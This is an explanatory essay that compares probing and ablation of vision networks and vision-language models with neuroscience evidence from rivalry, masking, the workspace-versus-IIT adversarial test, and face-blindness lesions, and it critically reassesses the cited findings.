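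In 2007 the neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox proposed an explanation of why object identity should become easier to decode along the ventral stream. A population of neurons responds differently to an object as the object's position, lighting and background change. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* calls the set of all these responses an object manifold. At the retina, the manifolds of different objects are tangled together. Later stages untangle them until a linear readout can separate one object from another with a flat boundary.

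An invented example shows how this can happen even when the later stage adds no information. Two neurons respond to a head as it turns. Their responses *(x, y)*, measured from a baseline, trace a circle of radius 1 for actor A and a circle of radius 2 for actor B. Any pair of responses identifies the actor, but no straight line separates the circles because one lies inside the other. The next stage contains two neurons that respond with *x²* and *y²*. Their sum is always 1 for actor A and 4 for actor B, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the actors. The second stage adds no information about the actor's identity and loses some about the angle of the head, because *(x, y)* and *(−x, −y)* now produce the same response.

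According to *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, DiCarlo and colleagues later hypothesized that each local group of neurons makes its output less tangled than its input, so every stage would do a little of the untangling. HMAX, a model of object recognition by Riesenhuber and Poggio, uses two operations for this. One resembles a logical AND and responds to particular combinations of features. The other resembles a logical OR and keeps responding when the combination appears in a slightly different form. If DiCarlo and colleagues are right, a decoder might work best on activity from the last area of the ventral stream even though every area contributes to the untangling.

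*Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* measures the amount of information about objects separately from its format. For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much information its responses carried about object identity across views. They also trained a linear decoder to distinguish two objects using that neuron's responses to 23 views of each. Linear separability increased from V1 to area LL, which is further along the rat's visual pathway, and so did the decoder's ability to generalise to new views. Generalisation is the more demanding test because a decoder that had only learned which pictures were brighter would probably fail it.

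Comparing areas in this way requires care because separability depends on the number of neurons and objects as well as on the shapes of the manifolds. A comparison that uses 500 neurons from one area and 50 from another could favour the first area simply because it includes more neurons. Researchers can use every unit in a network, but they have only a small sample of neurons from each brain area, and those samples may not be equally representative.

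### Boundaries and depth in a vision transformer

Probes can also test for information other than class labels. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) used them to look for two spatial properties in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained only to classify images. He probed its patch tokens, 196 vectors of 768 numbers each, after the initial embedding (his layer 0) and after each of the 12 blocks.

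One probe predicted whether an object boundary crossed a patch, using photographs in which people had traced the contours. The other predicted the average distance to the surfaces in the patch, using indoor scenes with measured depths. Sanghavi scored boundary detection by average precision (AP), which is 1 when the probe ranks every boundary patch above every other patch. Random ranking would score about 0.34, the share of test patches that contained a boundary. The depth score is the average error as a fraction of 10 metres, so 0.0875 means 87.5 centimetres.

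| Layer | Boundary AP, trained | Boundary AP, random weights | Depth error, trained | Depth error, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.1076 | – |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 |

Training made boundaries and depth easier to decode. A copy with random weights scored nearly the same at every layer after the first few, while the trained model did much better in the middle layers. By layer 12, the trained model's advantage in detecting boundaries had almost vanished, and its depth error had risen by 13%.

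Sanghavi's central claim is that boundaries are decoded best at layers 5 to 6 and depth two or three layers later, at layer 8. He compares this order to the progression from edges to shapes in the primate visual cortex. But his results don't support a gap of two or three layers. The depth error at layer 5 equals the error at layer 8 to four decimal places, and the error at layer 6 is only 3 millimetres larger. Nonlinear probes, which Sanghavi also trained, decode depth best at layer 6 and boundaries best at layers 6 to 7.

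The layers where each score improved most, shown in the same table, are better evidence for an order. By layer 3, the boundary score had made 96% of its total gain, but the depth error had made only 20% of its total reduction. The depth error had made 95% of its reduction by layer 4, where it was 0.0887. So depth became readable about one layer after boundaries did. Even this comparison is rough, because the two probes used different photographs and different measures of success.

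### Removing and swapping the depth direction

A linear depth probe predicts *w·h + b*, where *w* is a list of 768 weights and *h* is the vector for a patch. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors. Sanghavi tested how much of the depth information lay along it by removing that component from every patch:

*h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ*

Here *ŵ* is *w* scaled to length 1. The probe's error increased by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction instead usually made little difference. Sanghavi reports a change of less than 1%, but his table lists increases of about 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6.

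Most of this follows from the arithmetic. After the ablation, *w·h′* is zero, so the same probe predicts the constant *b* for every patch. If the probe could decode any depth information before the ablation, its error must rise, by an amount that depends on how close *b* is to a typical depth. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to *w*, so removing it barely affects the prediction. Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually and found that the error rose smoothly. A partial ablation shrinks *w·h* by the chosen fraction, which would produce a smooth change for any probe, so this result doesn't answer the charge of circularity, although Sanghavi thought it did.

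Sanghavi concedes in his list of limitations that the experiment shows only that the probe depends on this direction, not that the model uses depth to classify images. A more informative test would train a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe recovered depth, other directions must have carried it too. If it failed, that would support the claim that depth lies along a single direction.

He also tried a narrow form of activation patching on 20 pairs of images with very different depths. At one layer, he replaced only the component of *h* along *ŵ* with its value from the other image. He then measured how far the predictions of depth probes at later layers shifted towards the other image's depth. A score of 1 means the prediction shifted all the way.

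| Layer patched | One layer later | Two layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 |

The altered depth signal faded over successive blocks, even though the residual stream carries each token's vector forward. Sanghavi concludes that each block partly rebuilds the signal from the rest of the vector, which still comes from the original image. On this account, depth is distributed across stages because several blocks keep recomputing it.

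The decay could also arise because each layer's probe has its own direction. Even if a block passed the altered vector on unchanged, the next probe would detect the alteration only to the extent that its direction overlapped with the previous probe's. If the overlap were half, the score would fall to about 0.5 without any rebuilding. Sanghavi's results are consistent with rebuilding, a gradual change in the direction that encodes depth, or both. Measuring the angles between successive probes would help distinguish these explanations.

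### The best layer depends on the task

Engineers want to know where a network's useful features are for practical reasons. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters to match images and videos with captions. They then froze it and tested its layers on other tasks, including tracking (following an object through a video), segmentation (assigning each part of an image to a category) and depth estimation. Higher scores are better for tracking and segmentation, while lower error is better for depth.

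| Task | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Depth error | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 |
| Segmentation | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 |

Bolya and colleagues also connected a language model to layer 41, 47 or 50 and fine-tuned the encoder. Layer 47 had the highest average score across four types of task, 78.1, compared with 76.9 for layer 41 and 75.9 for layer 50. Layer 50, the last layer, was much worse at questions about text and charts but slightly better at writing captions, the task closest to the model's original training.

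The tracking peak has been traced to a change in how attention works. Up to layer 32, each token attends mostly to nearby parts of the image. From layer 33 on, several background tokens become "global" tokens that every other token attends to. The tracking test matches tokens between frames by similarity, with no trained readout, so it can't use information stored in the global tokens. Depth estimation uses a trained decoder that can, and it peaks seven layers later. Both tasks need spatial information, but their peaks differ at least partly because the two tests extract it differently.

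Further training can also change which layers are most useful for a task, even in the same architecture. To improve the last layer for spatial tasks, Bolya and colleagues trained that layer to reproduce the model's own earlier features from layer 41. They combined this with training on the output of SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects, to preserve fine spatial detail. Afterwards, tracking was best at layer 50, with a score of 61.5, segmentation at layer 49 and depth at layer 46. The depth error at the last layer fell from 0.309 to 0.275, although the lowest error at any layer rose slightly, from 0.249 to 0.262. A separate procedure that trained the model together with a language model made the last layer best for every type of language task they tested.

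Image classes are sometimes easier to decode from the final layers of a vision network than from the middle. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) probed five kinds of vision transformer for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the final layers in BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, which were trained without class labels, and in a fourth model trained with them. Only AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image from the previous ones, did best in the middle. Skean and colleagues attribute the difference to that training objective, because language models that predict the next word have a similar peak.

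### Choosing layers for vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images usually take their visual input from a fixed layer of a vision network, often the second-to-last. A small network called a projector converts this input into a form the language model can use. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Answering*, tried other layers in two such models on seven sets of image and video tasks. Another layer did better than the usual one in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task set, but the best layer improved accuracy by only 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

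In the model that uses SigLIP as its vision network, the last layer was best for five of the seven tasks. In the model with CLIP, the best layers were the 20th to 23rd of 24. These peaks are much closer to the output than those in Perception Encoder, but the projector may explain part of that. Liu and colleagues did not retrain it for each layer, so the results depend on how compatible each layer is with a projector trained on the usual layer, as well as on the layer's content. Some of the gains are also too small to trust. On 500 action-recognition questions, one model improved from 32% to 33%, or five more correct answers.

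They also looked for a way to predict the best layer without running the whole model. For 100 images, they averaged each image's tokens into one vector and computed a normalised entropy from the eigenvalues *λj* of the matrix of similarities between those vectors:

*H = −Σ λj log λj / log min(N, d)*

*N* is the number of images and *d* is the length of each vector. A high value means that the images' vectors spread out in many directions. For SigLIP, the three layers with the highest entropy always included the best one, but the last three layers also included it on six of the seven tasks. For CLIP, the three highest-entropy layers included the best one on only two tasks. On a task about where people were looking, the layer with the highest entropy gave 26.5% accuracy, compared with 37% for the best layer. So a layer whose vectors vary widely across images doesn't necessarily hold the required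 information in a readable form.

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, question the search for a single best layer and propose a method that selects several. The method starts with a layer that predicts the labels well, then removes from every other layer whatever a linear regression can predict from the first. It next picks the layer whose remaining activity best explains the remaining error, adjusting for redundancy and for how evenly the activity spreads over its dimensions. The researchers report that combining layers this way consistently outperformed standard methods.

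This need not conflict with the robot-control experiments described earlier, where most combinations of layers did worse than the best single layer, because the layers in those experiments were not chosen for what each added to the others. A second layer can help if it makes different information linearly readable. For example, texture might be easier to read from one layer and object type from another. If a task needs both, no single stage is best for decoding the information it needs, even under a purely linear test.

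### What else a probe might be reading

A probe has its own trainable weights, so some of its accuracy may come from the probe rather than the representation. A linear classifier with 768 weights and an offset can usually fit any labels for up to 769 patches. Sanghavi trained his linear probes on 39,200 patches for boundaries and 132,300 for depth, so they were much less able to fit arbitrary labels. His nonlinear probes had about 197,000 parameters, more than the number of patches in either set. They read depth slightly less well than the linear probes, with a lowest error of 0.0920. He takes this as a sign that depth has a linear format, but the performance of a nonlinear probe that overfits is weak evidence about whether a nonlinear format is also present.

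John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probe capacity for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. A *control task* gives the probe random labels to learn. In a test of whether a model represents parts of speech, for instance, the researcher might assign a random part of speech to each distinct word, so that "cup" is always a verb and "run" always an adjective. The probe's *selectivity* is then

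*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A flexible probe that can memorise random labels has low selectivity, even if it is very accurate on the real ones. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses their formula, and notes that a low value leaves it unclear whether the probe exploited spurious features.

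The control also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74.48% on such a control task, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on the real one. This gap would usually be taken to mean that the probe was the least selective in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper indicated the opposite. That interpretation assumes that a representation can't contain information about random labels, but it can if each label depends on the word and the representation identifies the word.

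Even a very simple probe can use a property that is only correlated with the intended one. Depth in indoor photographs is correlated with height in the image, since the floor at the bottom is usually close to the camera. Transformers receive information about the position of each patch, so a probe can make reasonable guesses about depth without using any information about the scene. Sanghavi suggests that this is why his random-weight model did better than a constant guess. The comparison with random weights helps, but a trained model might also make position easier to read, which could explain part of its advantage.

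A control from language-model research could address the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Success depended on the state's position in the chain, so the researchers also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. A similar control for depth would shuffle the true depths among patches at the same place in different photographs. A probe trained on the shuffled values could learn only the average depth at each place, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from the scene.

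### What a peak layer locates

A peak in decoding accuracy marks the stage where a particular readout best recovers a given kind of information. A different readout can peak at a different stage, as with the global tokens in Perception Encoder. When the curve is almost flat near its top, the exact position of the peak means little. Sanghavi's depth error at layers 4, 5, 6 and 8 stayed within 1.2 centimetres of its lowest value, so a range of layers would describe the result better than layer 8 alone.

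The rise before the peak is more useful for finding where a network performs the computation. Three quarters of the total reduction in depth error came between layers 3 and 4, so block 4 is a good place to look. Attention in that block may have brought information about the rest of the room into each patch token. Or the tokens may already have contained that information in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. A well-trained nonlinear probe at layer 3 could help distinguish these possibilities.

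The decline after a peak is just as ambiguous. Sanghavi probed each patch token separately and left out the CLS token, so depth information that moved to that token would appear lost. The information might also have stayed in the patch tokens in a format that was harder to decode. Or the later blocks might have discarded it, either because they had already used it or because naming the objects in a picture never required it. The probe results are consistent with all of these explanations. Only an experiment that alters the depth signal and measures the change in the class scores could show whether the network uses it.

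## Evidence from a fixed stimulus seen or reported in different ways

When a decoder recovers a face from someone's brain activity, the activity could reflect the picture on the screen or what the person sees. The two usually change together, so experimenters keep the picture the same under conditions in which people see it only some of the time, and look for activity that changes with what they see.

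This removes the weakness in Teller's comparison of different stimuli, a test that even a linking proposition about the retina could pass. Let *S* be the stimulus, *P* the percept and *R* the activity of some area. The quantity of interest is

*I(P;R|S)*

which is the information the activity gives about the percept when we already know the stimulus. An area that only relays the picture scores zero. The retina may score slightly higher, because eye movements and noise can affect both its signals and what the person sees.

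A high score doesn't show that the percept forms in that area, because the activity could also have helped cause the percept or resulted from it.

### Rivalry, flash suppression and masking

In *binocular rivalry*, each eye receives a different picture, such as a face for the left eye and a house for the right. People see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, while both pictures stay on the screen. They rarely see a stable mixture. They press a button whenever what they see changes.

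*Flash suppression* lets experimenters decide when the switch happens. They show one eye a picture for a while, then suddenly show the other eye a different one. The viewer then sees only the new picture, although the old one is still in front of the first eye.

In *backward masking*, experimenters show a very brief picture, the target, followed by another pattern, the mask. If the mask comes soon enough, people don't see the target. On one account, the mask interrupts signals returning from later visual areas to earlier ones. Experimenters usually make the target easier to see by delaying the mask, so the stimulus is not quite fixed. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, point out that a neural difference between seen and unseen targets could then come from the change in timing. Experimenters can avoid this by comparing seen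 and unseen targets at the same delay, or by using a picture so faint that people detect it only some of the time.

### Does activity in V1 follow the percept?

Monkeys can learn to report which of two rival pictures they see. When physiologists recorded from monkeys under such conditions, about 20% of neurons in V1 changed their activity with the percept, compared with 60% to 90% in IT (summarised in Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys, 2025, *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*).

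In 1995, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested on anatomical grounds that people are not directly aware of the activity in V1. They proposed that visual awareness exists to supply the parts of the brain that plan voluntary actions with the best current interpretation of the scene. Those parts are in the frontal lobes, and V1 in the macaque has no direct connections to them. Their view allows that sight normally requires V1, just as it requires the retina. It is therefore consistent with the finding that damage to V1 usually destroys conscious sight, even when some unconscious abilities survive (blindsight).

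The argument is weak where it relies on the word "direct", because signals from V1 do reach the frontal lobes through other areas. Crick and Koch could reply that what arrives is those areas' interpretation of the signals, not V1's own activity. But that reply works only if a content must be available for planning in order to be conscious. Someone who separates experience from availability, as Block does, has no reason to accept this.

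The recordings also don't show whether V1 helps produce the percept. Most V1 neurons signal something other than the percept. The 20% that change with it might help produce it, or they might change only because later areas send signals back to them.

In 2000 Polonsky and colleagues reported that fMRI activity in human V1 rose and fell with the percept during rivalry, which seemed to conflict with the monkey results. In 2008 Maier, Leopold and colleagues measured both fMRI signals and neuronal firing in monkeys. When the monkeys stopped perceiving a picture that was still on the screen, the fMRI signal in V1 fell, but the firing of its neurons hardly changed. How closely V1 activity follows the percept therefore depends partly on whether experimenters measure blood flow or firing.

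### Neurons in the human lateral occipital complex

Vanhoyland and colleagues used all three methods in four patients with epilepsy who were already undergoing surgery to find where their seizures began. They recorded from the lateral occipital complex, a region towards the back and side of the brain that responds to shapes and objects, using five arrays in total, each with 96 recording channels.

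For flash suppression, the researchers used one picture of a face and one of a place. They showed one picture to the patient's weaker eye for a second, then added the other in the dominant eye for 0.4 seconds. On comparison trials, the second picture replaced the first in both eyes. One patient had no dominant eye and did not take part.

By the researchers' criteria, 23 of the 36 selective neurons (64%) followed the percept. Thirty-five of the 36 responded less strongly when suppression brought their preferred picture into view than when that picture physically replaced the other one. The patient saw the same picture in both cases, so a neuron that depended only on the percept should have responded equally. Vanhoyland and colleagues conclude that some of these neurons encode the sensory input. Part of the difference may arise because both eyes received the new picture during physical replacement,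 but only one eye received it during suppression.

The 64% figure is also specific to this pair of pictures. A neuron that did not follow the percept here might follow it with a different face and place.

Activity across the whole population gave a similar result. The researchers trained a linear decoder on the 100 milliseconds of activity that best distinguished the two pictures, then applied it to the rest of each trial. In three of the four arrays tested, the decoder's estimate shifted towards whichever picture had just come into view. In the fourth, it shifted only when the new percept was the face.

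During rivalry, decoders in three of the five arrays began to favour the next percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient pressed the button. Stockart and colleagues infer that the neurons represented the new picture before it became conscious. I think this inference is hasty, because a button press gives only the latest time at which the percept could have changed. The patient has to notice the change, decide that it is complete and move a finger. A second and a half is a long time for those steps, but rivalry often passes through a patchwork of the two pictures, and a patient might wait for the patchwork to clear before pressing. Vanhoyland and colleagues themselves warn against using this 1.5-second lead to argue that occipital areas start the switch.

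The rivalry experiment also had a confound. One patient first reported the picture shown to the dominant eye on 95% of trials, so a decoder could have predicted that patient's reports by detecting which eye received which picture. When the researchers left out this patient's array, the decoders still gave the face a higher probability on trials where patients reported seeing the face first.

In the masking experiment, a target appeared for 16 milliseconds, and patients then named its category. The researchers grouped trials with similar delays. One array distinguished seen targets better than unseen ones in every group, and another did so only for delays of 83 to 132 milliseconds. When the patient saw the target, neurons selective for its category fired 59% more strongly in the first array and 42% more strongly in the second.

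The difference between seen and unseen targets appeared after 95 milliseconds in one array and 165 in the other. In a separate test, neurons in those arrays began to respond differently to intact and scrambled pictures after 135 and 255 milliseconds, respectively. The difference between seen and unseen targets therefore began before the neurons signalled much about what the picture showed, so its earliest part is more likely to be a precursor of the percept than its basis.

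### What comes before and after a percept

Stockart and colleagues, who reviewed 37 articles based on recordings inside the human brain, treat precursors as one of two main obstacles in this research. People are more likely to see a faint picture when they are alert, paying attention or expecting it, so neural activity related to attention will differ between seen and unseen trials even if it is not part of the percept. Vanhoyland and colleagues tested for this by trying to predict from the 300 milliseconds before each target whether the patient would see it, but their decoders performed at chance. The local state before the target is therefore unlikely to have differed between seen and unseen trials, though attention might have varied in areas they did not record.

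In 2012, Jaan Aru and colleagues tried to separate the percept from the evidence that leads to it. Both strengthening a blurred or faint picture and showing people a clear version beforehand increased how often they said they saw it. Of seven category-selective recording sites in the visual cortex, six responded to the stronger picture and none to the earlier exposure. Aru and colleagues concluded that these areas were not part of the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC). But the earlier exposure might have changed only what people were willing to report, in which case activity in these areas could still have followed the percept.

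The other obstacle is that after people see something, they remember it, think about it and prepare to report it. These processes occur mostly on trials where the stimulus is seen, so an experimenter can easily mistake the resulting brain activity for activity underlying the percept, especially in the frontal lobes, which help to plan the report.

*No-report* experiments try to remove these effects. In some, people do another task and fail to notice a shape until they are told about it, and researchers compare the brain's response to the shape before and after they are told. In others, researchers use involuntary eye movements or pupil changes to identify which of two rival pictures a person is seeing. A third approach varies the strength of a picture and assumes that people see the stronger version more often. Vanhoyland and colleagues also needed no reports in their flash suppression experiment,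 because they had established beforehand that the old picture disappeared.

Stockart and colleagues used the third approach with electrodes in 29 patients. They trained decoders to distinguish seen from unseen faces, using recordings from a task in which patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face. When patients had to delay their reports, the same decoders worked in every region tested. When patients made no report, the decoders could still distinguish stronger from weaker faces using activity in the ventral visual cortex, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex.

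This is good evidence that the activity in visual cortex does not come from reporting. It is weaker evidence that the activity reflects seeing, because the faces in the final test differed in strength. If the patients had seen stronger faces more often during training, the decoders may partly have learned to detect strength. The failure in the frontal cortex isn't evidence that such activity is absent there, because the electrodes recorded large groups of neurons and could have missed a small population. Stockart and colleagues also say that animal studies without reports have found clear prefrontal contributions.

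People can still think about what they see when they don't have to report it. They may also pay less attention, and so see less. Even a careful report depends on how much evidence a person requires before saying "I saw it". No single experiment seems able to control for all three problems.

### A test of two theories

Two leading theories of consciousness also differ on the role of the frontal lobes. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, a content becomes conscious when a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, makes it available to many systems across the brain. The theory gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central role in this process. *Integrated information theory* (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself as a whole. Its proponents expect the relevant network to lie mainly in a "hot zone" of temporal, parietal and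 occipital cortex, towards the back of the brain.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested both theories in 256 people, using fMRI in 120, magnetoencephalography (MEG, a measure of the brain's magnetic fields taken from outside the head) in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34. Proponents of the theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. ARC-COGITATE, the consortium that ran the study, names Stanislas Dehaene as the proponent of workspace theory. Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Koch, who had earlier argued alongside Crick against V1, represented IIT.

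Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw a rare target. Every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment did not compare seeing with not seeing. As Stockart and colleagues explain, this design can't isolate an NCC, but it can provide evidence against a candidate, because an area that carries no information about something people plainly see is unlikely to be where they see it.

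The workspace proponents predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry both the category of a picture and its orientation, such as whether a face looked left or right. They also predicted ignition when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, with little activity in between. The IIT proponents predicted that activity at the back would last as long as the picture did. The recordings from inside the skull gave these results:

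| Measure | Posterior cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Telling faces from objects | Over 95% correct, for about as long as the picture lasted | About 70% correct, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds |
| Telling which way a face was turned | About 95% correct when averaging over trials | No better than chance |
| Electrodes with the predicted pattern over time | 25 of 657 | 0 of 655 |

The category results fit both theories' predictions, but the orientation results did not fit workspace theory's. MEG did detect a weak prefrontal signal for orientation, with 35% decoding accuracy where chance was 33%, but the signal may have spread from areas further back. No prefrontal electrode responded at both the beginning and the end of a picture in the way workspace theory predicted. A further analysis found one electrode that responded at both times, but earlier than expected.

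The IIT result is weaker than the contrast in the table suggests. Only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active for as long as the face was shown. Information about which way the face was turned also faded from posterior areas after half a second, although people could still see the face.

Adding prefrontal activity to posterior activity did not improve decoding. Both theories predicted this, so the result does not favour locating the percept at the back of the brain. On the workspace view, the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information it receives from sensory areas and need not add any of its own.

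The IIT proponents had also predicted lasting synchrony between early visual areas (V1 and V2) and the areas selective for faces or objects. In their theory, the early areas contribute details such as contours and position to the percept, a role that Crick and Koch had denied V1. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted. Workspace theory's prediction also failed on the agreed measure, since the electrodes showed no synchrony of the predicted kind between the selective areas and the prefrontal cortex. When the researchers instead measured whether signals grew stronger and weaker together, they did find the brief prefrontal connection that workspace theory predicts.

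The IIT proponents replied that the results overall support their claim that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness. They blamed the missing synchrony on poor coverage, since there were only 12 electrodes in V1 and V2 compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also acknowledged that they might have predicted the wrong frequencies. Their point about coverage is fair, but the data don't establish sufficiency, because the participants' prefrontal cortex was also active when the pictures appeared. Researchers would need to show that people can see normally without the prefrontal contribution.

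*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) notes that workspace proponents have published their own interpretation of the data. One possible defence is that the prefrontal cortex holds only a pointer to contents stored at the back of the brain, an idea that Stockart and colleagues mention. This would explain why orientation was hard to find there, but not why the prefrontal cortex failed to respond when each picture ended. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing response either, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other areas responded when they disappeared. A defender could say that the workspace does not update when an unimportant picture disappears, but that would revise a prediction the proponents had made in advance.

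*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test both theories again in non-human primates and mice. Denser recordings from the animals' early visual areas could show whether the missing synchrony was a problem with the electrodes or with the theory.

### Models that answer against the image

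A standard network produces the same activity each time it receives the same input, so it has no counterpart to the spontaneous switches of rivalry. The nearest comparison is a conflict between an image and the associations a model learned in training. For example, a vision-language model might answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana in a picture. The information about blue may never have passed from its vision network to its language model, or it may have arrived but had too little effect on the answer.

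*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations in ten models, using 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours. Linear probes could already read the colour a tenth of the way through the language model's layers, with an area under the curve above 0.86 in every model. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model gave the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. The colour had therefore passed through the vision network and remained readable even when the answer was wrong.

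To follow the two possible answers through the layers, the researchers treated each layer as if it were the last:

*score(blue) = LN(h) · w*

Here *h* is the vector of the last token in the prompt, LN is a rescaling step, and *w* contains the output weights for the word "blue". The score for "yellow" uses the output weights for that word instead. The score for the colour in the picture took a stable lead, on average, 36% to 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

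Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models fail at choosing between the two answers, not at encoding the image. The probes are better evidence for this than their finding that the gap between the two answers' final scores predicted a model's success rate, while the strength of its encoding did not. They counted an answer as correct when the colour in the picture had the higher final score, so the gap was almost bound to predict success.

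The layer where the correct colour takes the lead is not necessarily where the choice happens. The researchers copied the activity of all tokens at a layer chosen by this analysis from a run on a yellow banana into a run on the blue one. This switched between 60% and 84% of answers to the usual colour across the nine models tested. However, this patch replaces everything the later layers receive, so it should work at any layer. Patching only the image tokens is more informative. It switched between 51% and 84% of answers, while patching only the text tokens switched at most 2%, so the colour information that mattered was still mostly in the image tokens.

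Attempts to correct the models also pointed to earlier layers. The researchers modified the models' activity by adding a direction that distinguished altered pictures from normal ones. In one model, adding it at layer 3 raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, but adding it at the layer where the correct answer usually took the lead raised accuracy by no more than 0.3 points.

The comparison with rivalry is loose because the right and wrong answers came from different pictures. In a side test that came closer to holding the stimulus fixed, the researchers asked three models about each picture in eight different wordings. The leading answer stayed the same across all eight for 81.7% of the pictures. For the rest, the answer changed with the wording, and probing those cases would show whether the colour was equally readable each time.

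Even that experiment would compare reports, not percepts. A person in a rivalry experiment sees something, and the button press is evidence of what they see. With the model, we have an image, internal activity and an answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that models "see" well, but they mean that the activity encodes the colour. Nothing in the study shows that the model has percepts, so we can't say whether a model that answers "yellow" is like someone who sees a yellow banana, or like someone who sees a blue one and says "yellow" out of habit.

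In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues claimed that language models contain a subspace, a limited set of directions in their activity, that resembles a workspace. If so, the resemblance is in how the model makes information available to its own later processing, which a system could do without having experience. Nobody appears to have shown anything similar in a vision encoder. A vision transformer's CLS token gathers information, but that is not enough, because a workspace would also have to make the information available to many different processes.

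## Evidence from lesions and ablations

A decoder can recover information from activity that the rest of the system ignores. Researchers can test whether the system needs a part by observing what it does without it. Neurologists study people who have lost brain tissue to strokes, injuries or surgery, while interpretability researchers ablate units, layers or connections in networks.

If someone can no longer recognise faces after losing a piece of cortex, the brain needed that piece to recognise faces, but the piece didn't necessarily hold a representation of faces. It might have computed something simpler that later areas needed, or the damage might have cut fibres passing underneath it. Researchers also often test patients months or years after the injury, when the rest of the brain has had time to reorganise.

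### Double dissociation

Suppose a stroke leaves a woman unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise cups and chairs. Face recognition may depend on a part of the brain that object recognition doesn't need. Or both may depend on the same part, and mild damage may affect face recognition first because faces look so alike and are harder to tell apart.

A *double dissociation* adds a second person with the opposite pattern, who can recognize faces but not objects. If face recognition differed from object recognition only in being harder, this pattern could not occur, because damage that impaired object recognition would also impair face recognition.

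Two patients had contrasting impairments after brain damage. In 1993 McNeil and Warrington described W.J., who could barely recognise people's faces after a series of strokes, but who took up farming and learned to recognise individual sheep by their faces. In 1997 Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann described C.K., who had great trouble recognising objects after a head injury but recognised faces normally. When he looked at Arcimboldo's paintings of heads made of fruit and vegetables, he saw the faces but often not the fruit.

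These cases are good evidence that recognising faces and recognising objects depend on partly different processes. They are weaker evidence of where those processes are, because scans of C.K.'s brain showed no clear focal damage. They also do not prove that the brain has one module for each ability. In 1995 David Plaut described a network in which damage to one set of connections mainly impaired reading of abstract words and damage to another mainly impaired reading of concrete words, although neither set was specialised for one kind of word.

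### Face blindness

W.J.'s condition is called *prosopagnosia*, or face blindness. It usually follows damage to the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes, on the right or on both sides. People with prosopagnosia can generally tell that they are looking at a face, but they recognise friends by their voices or clothes.

The patient P.S. shows why it is hard to infer where faces are represented from a loss of face recognition. She had damage to the right inferior occipital cortex and the left fusiform gyrus. In 2003 Rossion and colleagues found that her intact right fusiform gyrus still responded more strongly to faces than to objects, even though she couldn't recognise people by their faces. Face-selective activity in that region was therefore not enough for recognition. The damaged occipital area may itself have represented something about identity, or the fusiform region may have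 needed signals from it.

The brain can also retain information about identity when recognition fails. In 1984 Russell Bauer showed a man with prosopagnosia familiar faces while reading out several names for each. The man did no better than chance at choosing the right name, but his skin conductance, a measure of arousal, tended to change most when he heard it. Some part of his brain still distinguished the faces, though he couldn't use the information to name them.

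### Blindsight and the role of V1

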